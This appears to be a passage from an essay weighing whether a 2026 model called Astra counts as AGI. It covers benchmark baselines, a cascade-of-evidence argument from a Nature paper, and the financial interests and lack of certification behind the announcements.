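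A typical adult would score about zero on FrontierMath Tier 4, so Astra's 97.6% puts it far above the ordinary human level in mathematics. But the benchmark doesn't measure the things that ordinary people do well. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He gave no example, so this is a prediction, though someone could test it.

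Even with a good human baseline, the result can depend on the unit of comparison. Astra beat the human baseline in the ARC games when measured by actions, but not when measured by cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at that rate. Actions are the right unit for ARC Prize's definition, but an employer concerned about expense would compare costs.

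### The argument that AGI came before Astra

A much better case than Huang's had appeared in *Nature* earlier in 2026, and it didn't depend on Astra. Eddy Keming Chen and his three colleagues argue that we call people generally intelligent without expecting them to be perfect, know every field or outdo every expert, so we shouldn't demand these things of a machine. In their view, a machine needs enough breadth and depth, but it doesn't have to think as people do. Since we can't look into other people's minds, we judge their intelligence by what they say and do, and they conclude that we should judge a machine's in the same way.

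Chen and colleagues describe a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence rather than relying on any single test. At the first level, a system can hold an ordinary conversation and do schoolwork. At the second, it performs like an expert in many fields, for example by solving competition problems and writing complicated programs. At the third, it makes revolutionary discoveries and consistently beats the leading experts. They think language models had already reached the first two levels. They don't require the third, because hardly anybody would reach it.

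A cascade is appealing because each level makes a trick a less plausible explanation. Eliza's method could get it through a few minutes of conversation, but not a physics exam. Later events have added to the evidence, because solving the Navier–Stokes problem is the sort of achievement that belongs at the third level.

However, the validity of a cascade depends on its tests, and adding more tests helps only if they don't share a fault. Suppose someone initially puts the odds at ten to one against a system being generally intelligent, and thinks a generally intelligent system is three times as likely as a narrow one to pass each of four tests. If the tests are independent, four passes multiply the odds by 81, and the probability rises from 9% to 89%. If the system can pass all four for one shared reason, such as having trained on similar questions, four passes provide no more evidence than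 one, and the probability rises only to 23%. Many benchmarks consist of short, well-specified questions with answers that a grader can check, so they are likely to share some faults.

The order of the levels is also a problem. The levels are "increasingly demanding" for people, but a machine that meets a higher level hasn't necessarily met the lower ones, as GPT-5's uneven profile showed.

Chen and colleagues can reasonably answer that people have gaps too. A patient with severe amnesia can't form new memories, but nobody says she has lost her general intelligence. This is persuasive about what the word "intelligence" means, but less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a machine can do a job, because the patient couldn't do most jobs. The argument also leaves the judge to decide how much breadth and depth is enough, so people who set different levels can accept all the evidence and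 still disagree.

Chen and colleagues do much better on the first two steps than Brockman or Huang, because they define general intelligence and apply the definition to a known type of system. But anyone who accepts their definition should conclude that AGI arrived before September 2026, while someone who prefers the charter's definition should still be waiting for evidence about most kinds of work. Musser likewise found that AGI is several years old by some of the older definitions, and that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others. It is hard to find a definition, stated in advance, by which AGI arrived with Astra.

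### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

The audit in DAF-AGI covers who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies it, which outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones stresses that a definition is less suitable as a public standard if its author profits from it, as a safety rule would be if the regulated firm had written it, though this doesn't make the definition false.

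The interests behind the September claims are easy to find. According to The Next Web, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang's post mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained Astra and another 400,000 to come. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

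The doubters have interests too. Marcus would lose a bet if AGI had been reached, and ARC Prize, which exists to measure a gap between people and machines, would have less to do if the gap closed. Neither interest is comparable to a $30 billion investment, but anyone judging the claim should note them.

Interests don't reliably predict what people say, either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had as much to gain as anyone, but shortly before the launch he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while also suggesting it was "sort of" here. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

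Nobody was responsible for certifying the claim. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had once agreed on no longer had a contract to interpret. Brockman referred to a US government review before release, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that this review is voluntary and doesn't amount to approval. ARC Prize verified the scores on its own games, but many of the other figures came from OpenAI. Marcus complained that enthusiasts got early access to Astra and sceptics did not. Giving an independent tester early access and publishing a definition beforehand would fix much of this, with little burden on the developer.

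OpenAI did follow something like this procedure for another claim about the same model. Its safety framework describes a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. As Fried explains, a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI wrote that description before Astra existed and attached consequences to reaching the level. When it found that Astra might reach it, the company delayed the release to add safety tests, then limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Although OpenAI was still judging its own product, a government or customer deciding how to respond to a new model will learn more from such a threshold than from an announcement that AGI has arrived.
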